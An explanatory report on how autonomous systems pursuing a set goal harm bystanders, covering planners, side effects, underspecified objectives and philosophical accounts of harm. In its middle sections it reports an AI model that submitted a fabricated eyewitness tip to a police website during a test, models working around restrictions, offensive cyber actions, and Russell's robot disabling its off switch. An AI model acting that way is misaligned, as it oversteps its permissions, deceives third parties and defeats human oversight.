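# Collateral harm by autonomous systems that pursue a programmed goal

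## How a machine is given a goal and comes to harm bystanders

An autonomous system is a machine that works out for itself how to achieve an objective that a person has set. Driverless cars, some weapons and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer are examples, and any of them can hurt people who have nothing to do with the task. Philosophers and lawyers argued about this kind of harm long before machines could cause it, mostly in the context of war and medicine. Engineers now have to answer some of the same questions in advance, because a machine that chooses its own actions needs a way to decide what to do when the quickest way to achieve its objective endangers a bystander.

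Suppose a driverless courier has to take a parcel across town, and three routes lead to the address.

| Route | Journey time | Chance of injuring a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| B | 14 minutes | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 22 minutes | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The figures are invented. If the sender tells the courier only to arrive as soon as possible, the courier takes route A. The difference in danger is hard to notice on a single trip, but a fleet making 10,000 such deliveries a day would injure about one pedestrian a day on route A and about one every hundred days on route C.

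### What a planner computes

The courier's planner compares possible courses of action and picks one. It works from a description of the present situation, which engineers call the state. This includes the vehicle's position and speed and what its sensors show of the road. The planner also has a set of actions available in that state, a model that predicts which states each action may lead to and how probable each of them is, and an objective function, which is a formula that scores a predicted course of events. The planner strings actions together into candidate plans, predicts the results, scores them and carries out the plan with the highest score.

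In a road vehicle this happens on several levels at once. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) describes how most driverless-car designs divide decisions into strategic, tactical and operational ones, a division that goes back to a 1985 account of human drivers. Choosing a route is strategic, choosing whether to overtake or give way is tactical, and steering and braking are operational. Much of the danger on route A arises at the strategic level, before any pedestrian is in view.

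The usual mathematical form for all this is the Markov decision process. The name refers to the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov and to a simplifying assumption: what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken in it, however the machine got there. The solution to such a process is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. A policy is more useful than a fixed list of moves, since the courier cannot know beforehand whether it will find the high street empty or full. The objective function gives a reward for each step, and a policy is as good as the total reward it can expect:

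$$V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The sum runs over the $T$ steps of the task, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a short trip, one can set it to 1 and ignore it.

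A destination fits into this scheme. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) set out the standard version in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, in which reaching a goal state ends the process and every step before that has a negative reward. Suppose the courier loses one point for every minute until it arrives. Route A then scores −10, route B −14 and route C −22, so route A is best. A policy that might never reach the goal has an expected total reward of minus infinity, so a courier that stayed in the depot to be safe would score worse than it would on any of the three routes.

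The planner's model may well include the accident. Suppose a collision delays the courier by an hour. Route A's 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision then adds about a third of a second to the expected journey, and the planner counts the harm to the pedestrian only as that delay. Even exactly correct odds of injury would not change the planner's choice of A, because no term in the reward refers to injury.

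Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a car whose reward depended only on how long each action took. The car drove between places in a small town, on roads with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. On each road it observed whether pedestrian traffic was light or heavy, then chose to drive 10 miles per hour below the limit, at the limit or 10 above it. It took the shortest route at high speed. Its state included the pedestrian traffic, but its reward gave it no reason to act on that information. Svegliato and colleagues call this kind of decision-making model "amoral", meaning that it describes only how to complete the task. The simulation is not evidence about commercial driverless cars, whose designers include much more than travel time in the objective. It does confirm that a designer with no hostile intent can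 produce a machine that is indifferent to bystanders by leaving them out of its reward.

### Agents that take their goal in words

An AI agent built on a language model works differently. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that, in a single exchange, such a model by itself does not keep a goal over time or act directly on outside systems. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, and let it run in a loop.

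The goal of a language model agent is an instruction in ordinary language. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, trained agents in a simulated house on instructions such as "Find and put all the apples in the fridge", and on programming problems where the goal was code that passes a set of tests. At each step, the model receives the goal and an observation, then writes out some reasoning and an action. The environment carries out the action and returns the next observation. For the courier, somebody had to write down a finite set of roads and a price per minute. An agent with a command line can issue any command it can type, and its operator has usually described the goal in one sentence.

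*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to get such a system to plan. Developers can keep a separate search program, which explores plans that the language model proposes and scores them with a learned function. This is close to the courier's planner. Or they can adjust the model itself with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The planning then happens inside the model, and nobody has written it down.

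The training still uses a reward, and the formula for expected total reward still applies. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the agent receives one amount for completing the task, may also receive smaller amounts for progress, and otherwise receives zero. Szot and colleagues gave a reward only at the end and only for success. Under either scheme, an agent that deletes a stranger's files on its way to the goal receives the same reward as one that leaves them alone.

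The finished agent is not necessarily indifferent to strangers, because the reward belongs to only one stage of training. The model has also learned from human writing, and often from human judgments about which answers are better, and both may have made considerate behaviour more likely. A trained agent also doesn't necessarily add up rewards as it works; it produces the kind of action that training has made probable. For this reason, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* limits the Markov description mainly to agents that developers have trained by reinforcement learning. An engineer can read the courier's objective function and see that it has no term for pedestrians, but to find out how much a trained agent's conduct allows for other people, she has to put it in situations where they are in the way and observe what it does.

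### Bystanders, side effects and collateral harm

A bystander is a person affected by the machine's actions who neither set the task nor takes part in it, such as the pedestrian on route A. A side effect is a change the machine causes that is neither its goal nor a step towards it. Most side effects don't matter to anyone, such as the courier slightly warming the air and wearing down its tyres.

The engineering literature concentrates on unwelcome side effects. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. Their example is a driverless car that obeys the traffic rules and yields to pedestrians, but drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks the people on the pavement. A planner that optimises travel time would choose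 to drive this way. The definition doesn't specify who must find an effect undesired, and people disagree about which effects are. *Be Considerate* (2021) cites a remark by the AI researcher Dario Amodei and colleagues that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. It adds that an effect one party welcomes may be bad for another, as when a courier robot pleases the customer by cutting through a quiet lane but annoys the residents.

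Collateral harm is harm to bystanders that results from pursuing the goal. It is usually a side effect, as the everyday sense of "collateral" suggests, but a machine can also harm a bystander as a means of completing its task. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an agent whose operator instructs it to reduce customer cancellations. The agent finds that aggressive, guilt-laden messages work, and it escalates into harassment. When a car soaks a pedestrian, the soaking does nothing to advance the journey, whereas the agent keeps customers from leaving by pressuring them. Both are collateral harm in the sense used here. The customer counts as a bystander despite being the target of the messages, because the customer neither set the task nor helps carry it out.

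If the courier's brakes fail on route C and it hits someone, the harm comes from a malfunction, and the remedy is a repair. Route A is dangerous even when every component works. Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly exclude system failure from their subject, but the distinction is less clear when perception is at fault. Their examples include a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that seized the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, having mistaken it for dust. One could call that a side effect of cleaning or a failure to clean the right thing, but the choice makes little difference except to which team handles the complaint.

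In misuse, the goal itself is harmful. Someone who sends the courier to run down a rival has asked for the injury, and a better planner only makes the harm worse. *Who Owns This Agent?* bases its whole classification on this point, separating operators who mean no harm from those who deploy an agent to cause it. Prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read, falls in the first category because the operator means no harm. Since the outsider is not innocent, any harm the agent does to people by following those instructions counts here as misuse by the outsider.

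Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) classify AI risks by other criteria in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They distinguish misuse, where the user intends harm; misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend; and mistakes, where the system did not know that harm would follow. They add structural risks, which arise between many parties with no single one at fault. Suppose a developer has seen the table of routes and releases the courier anyway, with arrival time as its only objective. The user means no harm, the planner's model includes the odds of injury, and the developer has accepted them. None of the categories fits this case comfortably. This is no great objection, since Shah and colleagues designed the categories to match harms with countermeasures and say that they overlap and do not cover everything. But the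 case shows that collateral harm can occur without bad intent or ignorance on anyone's part.

Harm to the user also needs to be treated separately, because a passenger who tells a driverless taxi to hurry has set the goal, stands to gain from it and can cancel it. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that users may accept a system as it is once they learn that its side effects are unavoidable, a choice that people on the pavement never get. But passengers can accept a danger only if they know about it, so one who was not told, or a child in the back seat, is in much the same position as a pedestrian.

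### When every course costs something

Many cases of collateral harm are easy to judge once somebody has noticed them. A case becomes a dilemma when every available course harms someone or gives up something that matters. The same routes can pose a dilemma on one trip but not another, depending on what the courier is carrying. If the parcel holds a birthday card, the courier should take the slower road. If it holds blood for a transfusion, the twelve minutes between A and C may seriously harm a patient, while the risk to pedestrians is unchanged.

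A safety requirement can also leave the planner with no permitted action. Saisubramanian and colleagues imagine that every road to the destination has puddles, so the car must either splash people or stay away. Svegliato and colleagues allow for an ethical requirement that rules out completing the task, and advise the developer in that case to reconsider the moral implications of the system. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* starts from a planner that removes every action that ends in a collision and then picks the best of the rest. This works well in normal traffic, but if every action ends in a collision, the vehicle needs a separate procedure. The paper therefore treats normal driving and dilemmas separately.

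Kolker and colleagues give a numerical example adapted from an older puzzle in ethics. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and his next supply is two hours away. He has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits, so he survives both with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. His neighbour Carla has insulin in her house, but he has no permission to enter. If he takes it, both live with probability 0.6, Hal alone dies with probability 0.15, Carla alone dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. Carla is a bystander because the plan is Hal's, and it raises her chance of dying from 0 to 0.25. Counting expected deaths favours the theft, at 0.5 against 0.84 for waiting, but a duty not to steal favours waiting. Kolker and colleagues reserve the word "dilemma" for conflicts like this between moral theories. This report uses it more broadly, since someone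 who only counted deaths would still have to choose between a course that probably kills Hal and one that may kill Carla.

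## Why naming the destination does not settle the means

Someone who gives the courier an address has fixed where the trip ends. All three routes in the table end there, and one of them is a hundred times as dangerous to pedestrians as another. The argument that somebody has to supply more than the address takes five steps:

1. A destination picks out a set of end states, here the ones in which the parcel is at the address.
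2. Many courses of action lead to an end state in that set.
3. Those courses of action differ in what they do to other people.
4. The destination does not rank them by that difference, because all of them end at the address.
5. So if the machine is to prefer the less harmful ones, something other than the destination must make it do so.

In symbols, let $g(\pi)$ be 1 if a policy $\pi$ reaches the destination and 0 if it does not, and let $h(\pi)$ be the chance that it injures someone. Then

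$$g(A)=g(B)=g(C)=1,\qquad h(A)>h(B)>h(C).$$

Any score computed from $g$ alone is the same for all three routes, so it cannot rank them by $h$. A more capable planner would find more routes with $g=1$ but would have no better grounds for choosing among them.

By definition, a destination specifies only an end state. Whether many routes lead to it, with different effects on other people, depends on the environment, and engineers can sometimes limit the environment to a single route. A driverless train on a fenced track has only one way to reach the next station, because its builders settled the means when they laid the rails and put up the fence. Nobody has done the same for open streets or the open internet.

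A courier given only an address might happen to take route C, so this conclusion does not imply that the machine will hurt anyone. In practice, people usually add "as soon as possible" or "as cheaply as possible", which ranks the routes by time or money, not by risk to pedestrians. With the invented figures from the table, a fleet making 10,000 deliveries a day would injure about one pedestrian a day if it always took the fastest route, and about one every three days if it chose a route at random for each delivery.

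### Indifference and small gains

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagine a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. They argue that an objective function covering only one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give no weight to the rest, and that a machine optimising it might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

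For a planner that maximises a score, indifference has an exact meaning. Suppose the faster of two plans saves $\Delta t$ minutes and adds $\Delta h$ to the expected number of injuries. If the objective function puts a weight of $w$ minutes on each injury, the planner takes the faster plan whenever

$$\Delta t > w\,\Delta h .$$

An objective function that omits injuries has $w=0$. The right-hand side is then zero however large $\Delta h$ is, so any saving of time is enough.

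A fourth route, D, might take one second less than A but have a 1 in 3,000 chance of injuring a pedestrian instead of 1 in 10,000. The courier's planner would choose D, even after accounting for the hour's delay a collision would cause. Over 10,000 deliveries, switching from A to D saves the fleet less than three hours of driving and injures more than three people instead of one. Most human drivers would not accept any extra danger to save a second, but an optimiser will pursue any gain, however small, unless somebody builds in a minimum.

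A weight of zero does damage mainly because dangerous plans are often faster than safe ones. To be safe, the courier has to slow down at crossings and go the long way round the school. A planner that searches hard for speed will therefore tend to strip out precautions, even though it isn't trying to hurt anyone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the general point in a 2014 comment for the website Edge that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Amodei and colleagues add that side effects are likely to be bad on average, since they disrupt a status quo that may already reflect what people want.

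Their cautious wording ("may", "might") is warranted because the inference depends on how thoroughly the machine optimises. A courier that accepted the first route it found under half an hour would also put no weight on pedestrians' safety, but it wouldn't sacrifice that safety to save a second. The inference also doesn't apply directly to a language model agent, because its conduct depends on more than its reward.

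*Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) compares machines trained by reinforcement learning to act utilitarians, who judge each act by whether it produces more good than any alternative. Roff argues that this kind of reasoning leads to unintended and undesired outcomes if designers under-specify the good. The courier does resemble a utilitarian in how it adds up and compares outcomes, but it leaves pedestrians out of the sum from the start. An impartial utilitarian would count a pedestrian's broken leg in full and would never choose route D to save a second.

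### From Wiener to Russell

This worry predates the mathematics of planning now used to express it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science* in 1960. He argued that anyone who uses a machine that acts too fast for people to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His examples include the sorcerer's apprentice, who almost drowns because he cannot stop his enchanted broom from fetching water, and a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. In both, the harm falls on the person in charge, and stopping the broom or the factory in time would have prevented most of it.

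The physicist Max Tegmark gives a modern example in *Life 3.0* (2017). A passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and the car takes the request literally. It does what the passenger asked, but the passenger arrives covered in vomit and pursued by helicopters. In Tegmark's view, people leave their most widely shared preferences out of their requests because they think them too obvious to mention. He tells the story as a joke at the passenger's expense, but the helicopters were presumably chasing the car because it had also endangered everyone else on the road.

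In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes a robot sent to fetch coffee. If that is its only objective and it plans well enough, it has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once switched off. It needs no built-in instinct for survival. Wiener feared that people would be too slow to intervene. Russell's example makes this problem worse, because a person quick enough to reach the switch becomes an obstacle to the task, as does a customer ahead of the robot in the queue.

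These thought experiments assume a machine that pursues only one objective and finds the best way to achieve it. They show what such a machine would have reason to do, but not how closely any actual machine resembles it. Most replies to the underspecification argument are proposals for building machines unlike this one.

### Putting everything into the goal

Amodei and colleagues agree that a designer can add a missing concern to the goal, for example by penalising the robot for knocking over the vase. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and they say it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every possible disruption. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, a commentary on language models that try to report their users to the police, compares the task to legislation, which would be much easier to make and enforce if people could write reasonable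 rules for every situation. It also points out that the standing instructions for one such model, Claude 4, had grown to the length of a book chapter, and that longer instructions leave more room for conflict. For example, a model instructed to respect privacy and not to assist crime has no obvious course when a user's private messages describe a crime.

One could try to replace the list with a general clause, such as "deliver the parcel and hurt nobody". Success then means arriving without injuring anyone. Every route in the table carries some risk, so no route guarantees success, but its probability is 0.9999 on route A and 0.999999 on route C. A planner that maximises this probability takes C, even when the parcel is blood for a patient who is running out of time. It would also take a five-hour detour that was very slightly safer, because the new goal gives no weight to delay. To protect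 both the pedestrians and the patient, somebody has to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, and adding items to a list does not settle that.

Full specification works in small, closed settings. The rules of chess cover everything a chess program can do to the board, and the owner of a sealed warehouse with no people in it can make a fairly complete list of what the robots might break. Amodei and colleagues note that side effects are similar across very different tasks, since knocking over furniture is probably bad in most of them. This gives some hope for general methods that penalise effects nobody listed. The argument still holds where full specification succeeds, because a goal that includes the safety of everyone along the way covers the means as well as the destination.

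### Forbidding particular acts

Another approach is to keep the goal and give the machine a list of things it must never do. Such a list is short, people can check whether the machine kept to it, and nobody has to decide how many minutes an injury is worth. Roff suggests that AI researchers look to such constraints and, borrowing from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, describes them as devices for countering specific evils.

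In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic relied on a list like this while testing one of its language models, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the model's task was to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The pages were live, and one of them, on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, had a form for sending the Philadelphia police anonymous tips about homicides.

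At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in and submitted the form. It wrote that the sender might have information about the case and remembered "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, around the time in question, according to the text that The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reproduces from Anthropic's report. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model ended the message by asking the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but it left the optional name and contact boxes blank.

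The tip went to a spam folder and never reached investigators. Police found no sign that anyone had broken into their systems. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, stopped the automated test and notified the department on 7 October. The police, who called the delay unacceptable, made the incident public on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, *Investigating unintended model actions*. In PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026), police spokesman Eric Gripp said that a person reviews every tip before detectives follow it up, and that a tip is only "a lead to assess". He added that the department's safeguards had limited the impact, but that it was no less serious for an AI system to present fabricated information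 as if it came from a person who knew about a homicide.

Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The company acknowledged in its report that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The tip complied with almost all of them. It required no account or purchase, and the blank boxes avoided the ban on personal data. Only the ban on destructive submissions comes close to covering it. An invented witness statement could reasonably be called destructive because it could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, but someone who took "destructive" to mean deleting records or breaking web pages might disagree. Banning only destructive submissions also suggests that other submissions were acceptable.

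Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The tip doesn't fit that description well, because nothing stood in the model's way. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues more convincingly in an article for PhillyVoice that the model treated anything not on a list of forbidden actions as acceptable. The list didn't mention the police, the victim's family or anyone who matched a detective's description, all of whom were bystanders to a software test.

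A longer list would have stopped this tip. But a flat ban on submitting forms would also stop an agent from using most search boxes, and a ban works only if the agent recognises the forbidden act before committing it. Search Engine Journal reports that in a different test, which did require Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, the model submitted several times by mistake because it expected another confirmation page.

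Lior would have companies specify what an agent may do as well as what it may not, and check anything it sends into the real world. A list of permitted acts fails more safely, because the agent won't do something that was left off by mistake. But an entry can still be too broad, and permission to "fill in forms" would have let the tip through. A human check would probably have caught it, but the amount of checking grows with every task. Anthropic chose to limit what its tests could reach. It first added a validation step to future tests, then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Cutting off access is more like fencing the railway track than writing a better list of rules, and it isn't an option for a product that people buy to use the internet.

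The harm in this case was slight. Anthropic wrote that the incidents it had identified "had minimal real-world impact" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). The tip did little harm largely because it went to a spam folder. Lior is more concerned about scale, and calculates that if agents do a million tasks a day, a mistake that happens once in 10,000 tasks will happen about 100 times a day.

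### Inferring what the person wants

A machine might do better if it treated the instruction as evidence of what the person wants. Amodei and colleagues discuss one version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent and a human work together to achieve the human's goals. Russell's remedy for the coffee robot is similar. The machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn from what they say and do.

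Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose the courier could save two minutes by driving across a school playground. It thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the sender would approve, which makes the shortcut worth 2 points, and a 0.1 chance that she would be appalled, which makes it worth −50. The expected values are

$$\text{drive across: } 0.9\times 2-0.1\times 50=-3.2,\qquad \text{stay on the road: } 0,\qquad \text{ask first: } 0.9\times 2+0.1\times 0=1.8 .$$

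Asking the sender is the best option unless the penalty for asking exceeds 1.8 points, because the courier then takes the shortcut only if the sender agrees. Similarly, a coffee robot that was unsure whether its owner still wanted coffee would have reason to leave the off switch alone, because an owner who reaches for it probably has information the robot lacks.

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues thought that practical systems were still far from having a model of people rich enough to avoid undesired side effects in general. Language models have since become much better at working out what a person means. In the Philadelphia case the inference was not difficult, because no AI company wants its model to give false evidence to the police. But nobody is on hand to answer questions when an automated test works through random web pages late on a Saturday night, partly because companies automate such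 tests to avoid needing someone there.

A deeper problem is that inferring what the user wants protects bystanders only as far as the user cares about them. In the playground calculation, the −50 stands for the sender's disapproval. If the sender is in a hurry and doesn't care about the playground, the courier can become certain that she approves, and driving across is then worth 2 points. The children are in as much danger as before, even though the courier has understood the sender perfectly.

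Amodei and colleagues recognize this and say that the real aim would be to understand all other agents, including humans, and avoid harming their interests. But the interests of the pedestrians on route A conflict with those of the patient waiting for blood, so knowing exactly what each of them wants would not determine which way the machine should drive. Amodei and colleagues also suggest making the machine uncertain about its reward, with a built-in assumption that random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good. This would give strangers some protection without anyone having to ask what they want, but the designer must still choose a baseline for measuring changes.

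### Relying on a sensible listener

One might object that the argument oversimplifies how people give instructions. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to get to the airport as fast as possible doesn't need to add "without driving on the pavement", because the driver already knows that. Between competent speakers, "as fast as possible" means as fast as the law and ordinary decency allow, so the passenger has settled much about the means without listing any of it.

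This is a fair description of how people talk, but it doesn't help the courier, whose planner receives a formula and cannot infer unstated limits from it. It applies better to language models, which have learned from the writing of people who take such limits for granted. A language model agent is much less likely than Tegmark's car to take a request for speed completely literally, and a developer can reasonably count that in its favour.

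But the objection supports the argument's conclusion. If the driver keeps off the pavement because of what she knows and cares about, then she is supplying limits that the destination leaves out. Passengers can rely on her because she has grown up among other people, has passed a driving test and would be hurt in a crash herself. A developer who wants to rely on a language model in the same way needs evidence that it stays within the same limits when it acts.

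The Philadelphia tip is evidence against assuming that a system given a goal will rule out unacceptable means on its own. Lior argues that a human worker with the same instructions would still have known not to send the police a made-up eyewitness account, which is surely right. Lior's further claim, that the model had no such common sense to fall back on, may go too far. The model knew enough about tips to write a plausible one, and Anthropic's provisional reading of the transcript is that it was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. It may have failed to connect what it knew about police work with the button it was about to press. Recognizing the risk of harm doesn't always stop a model either. In an assessment of separate cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real-world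 harm.

Common sense also does not settle the harder cases. Any sensible driver would refuse to mount the pavement to deliver a birthday card. But of two sensible drivers carrying the blood for the transfusion, one may take route A and the other route B, even though both understand the instruction and know the odds. They disagree about how much danger to strangers the patient's need can justify, and listening to the sender more carefully would not resolve that disagreement.

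## What counts as harm to a bystander

The two drivers carrying the blood disagree about how much danger is acceptable, but both would want to avoid putting a pedestrian in hospital who would otherwise have walked home. A machine that must limit harm needs a version of that idea it can apply as a test. The drivers' version is close to the counterfactual comparative account, on which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The philosopher Erik Carlson, who criticizes this account, calls it "probably the most widely held". Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, uses possible worlds to define it, so that an event is harmful to a person overall if she is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur.

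Harm is measured against what would have happened otherwise, which may differ from the person's condition beforehand. If a patient's condition worsens in an ambulance but would have worsened faster at home, the ride does not harm her.

### Where the simple test fails

One difficulty is pre-emption, in which one cause does damage that another was about to do. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone near two camps, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone cannot tell for certain which camp is which. It bombs one of them because this gives the refugees the best chance, but it hits the refugees. The rebels would have killed them anyway, so the bombing left them no worse off than they would otherwise have been, and on the counterfactual account it did not harm them. The philosopher Ben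 Bradley made the same point in "Doing Away with Harm" (2012) with a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body.

The account also has trouble distinguishing harming someone from failing to benefit them. Suppose the courier has an empty seat, and its software evaluates offering a lift to a woman waiting for a bus in the rain but rejects that option. Without that decision she would have got home early and dry, so the account implies that the courier harmed her. Most people would say that it only failed to do her a favour. A planner that counted every missed favour as a harm would rarely finish a delivery, because it would keep stopping to help people.

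In the literature's usual example, Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he might have given to Robin. *Doing Harm* (2023) discusses a defence by Justin Klocksiem, who argues that a harm can exist without anybody having done it, so Robin suffers a harm but Batman does not harm him. This distinction may make the account defensible as a theory of what is bad for Robin, but it is less useful for the courier, whose planner has to determine which of its own acts count as harming someone.

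Bradley concluded that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

### Comparing with a default action

An engineer could follow Bradley's advice by scoring only how well off people end up. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows what such a score would miss, using the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients recover, so a planner that scores only survival would rate them equally. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

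To capture that preference, they compare the actual outcome with the outcome under a default action, here giving no treatment. When the possible outcomes are few enough to list, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\;\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $x$ is the circumstances and $y$ is the outcome. The default action is $\bar a$, $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have produced, and $y^*$ ranges over the possible values of that outcome. $P$ is the probability of each value given what actually happened, and $U$ measures how well off the affected person is. The maximum with zero means that only shortfalls relative to the default count. A patient who would have done worse under the default contributes nothing, so her gain cannot cancel another patient's death. To judge an action in advance, one averages $h$ over the outcomes it might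 have.

In the medical example, let $U$ be 1 if the patient lives and 0 if she dies. The expected harm is then the probability that a patient dies after treatment and would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues suppose that half the patients would recover unaided, 40% are resistant to treatment 1 and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2, and that these traits are independent. The only patients who die after treatment 1 are resistant patients who would also have died without it, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills the allergic patients, half of whom would have recovered unaided, so its expected harm is $0.2\times0.5=0.1$.

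| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient lives | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dies, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Lives, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The bottom row shows the rise in survival from 0.5 to 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, so a planner that maximises expected utility will accept any amount of harm for an equal amount of benefit. A fleet of driverless cars could resemble treatment 2 by injuring fewer people than human drivers do while still harming some pedestrians whom a human driver would have missed.

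Counting harm separately can substantially change a decision. Richens and colleagues applied their formula to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. The model predicted that a lower dose would reduce expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%, compared with the dose that gave the greatest average improvement. Nobody used these predictions to treat patients.

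The formula cannot be calculated from outcome statistics alone. A trial of treatment 2 would show that 80% of patients recover, but nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The expected harm would be 0 if the allergy occurred only in patients who would have died without treatment, and 0.2 if it occurred only in patients who would have recovered. The trial results would be the same in both cases, so a planner needs a causal model.

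Penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1 would avoid this problem in the example, but it is not a general solution. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any objective function based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the best-scoring action needlessly harmful. An action is needlessly harmful if another would serve the person at least as well with less expected harm. Retraining the machine in the changed environment does not help. The theorem does not show how often a working machine would meet such a change.

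### Asking what caused the loss

Beckers and colleagues start from causation. On their account, an act harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below a default level of wellbeing, $d$.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition uses a definition of causation that Halpern developed earlier. Under this definition, an act caused an outcome if switching to the alternative act would change the outcome while some set of other facts is held as it actually was.

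In the drone case, the rebels did not kill the refugees, because the refugees were already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees live. The bombing therefore caused their deaths, and if the default is that they stay alive, it harmed them. The woman at the bus stop, however, had no claim to a lift. If the default is an ordinary wait for the bus, she never falls below it, and the courier has not harmed her. Beckers and colleagues note that the default can vary with local custom. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where the waiter can reasonably expect one, but not in a country where nobody expects tips.

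The verdict can also depend on which alternatives one considers. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, Bob's driverless car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, and he would need ten seconds to take over. His car swerves into a fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. Beckers and colleagues say that an action "strictly" harms someone only if the alternative would not have been even worse. If doing nothing was the only alternative, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an alternative, the swerve strictly harmed him.

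In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston disputes Alastair Norcross's view that we can say only that an act is worse for someone than one alternative and better than another. Unlike Norcross, *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* keeps a general notion of harm, but it gives priority to the alternatives relevant to the question at hand. Norcross's comparisons might be enough for a planner, which always has a list of candidate plans, but a court deciding whether Bob has a claim needs to know which plans belonged on that list.

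Richens and colleagues object that an action can cause a bad outcome without doing harm. In their example, a soldier is drowning and an officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Beckers and colleagues' account allows us to hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. If the officer had then attempted the rescue, neither sharpshooter would have fired and the soldier would have lived, so on this account the officer harmed him by staying on the bank. On Richens and colleagues' account, the officer did no harm because the soldier would have died either way.

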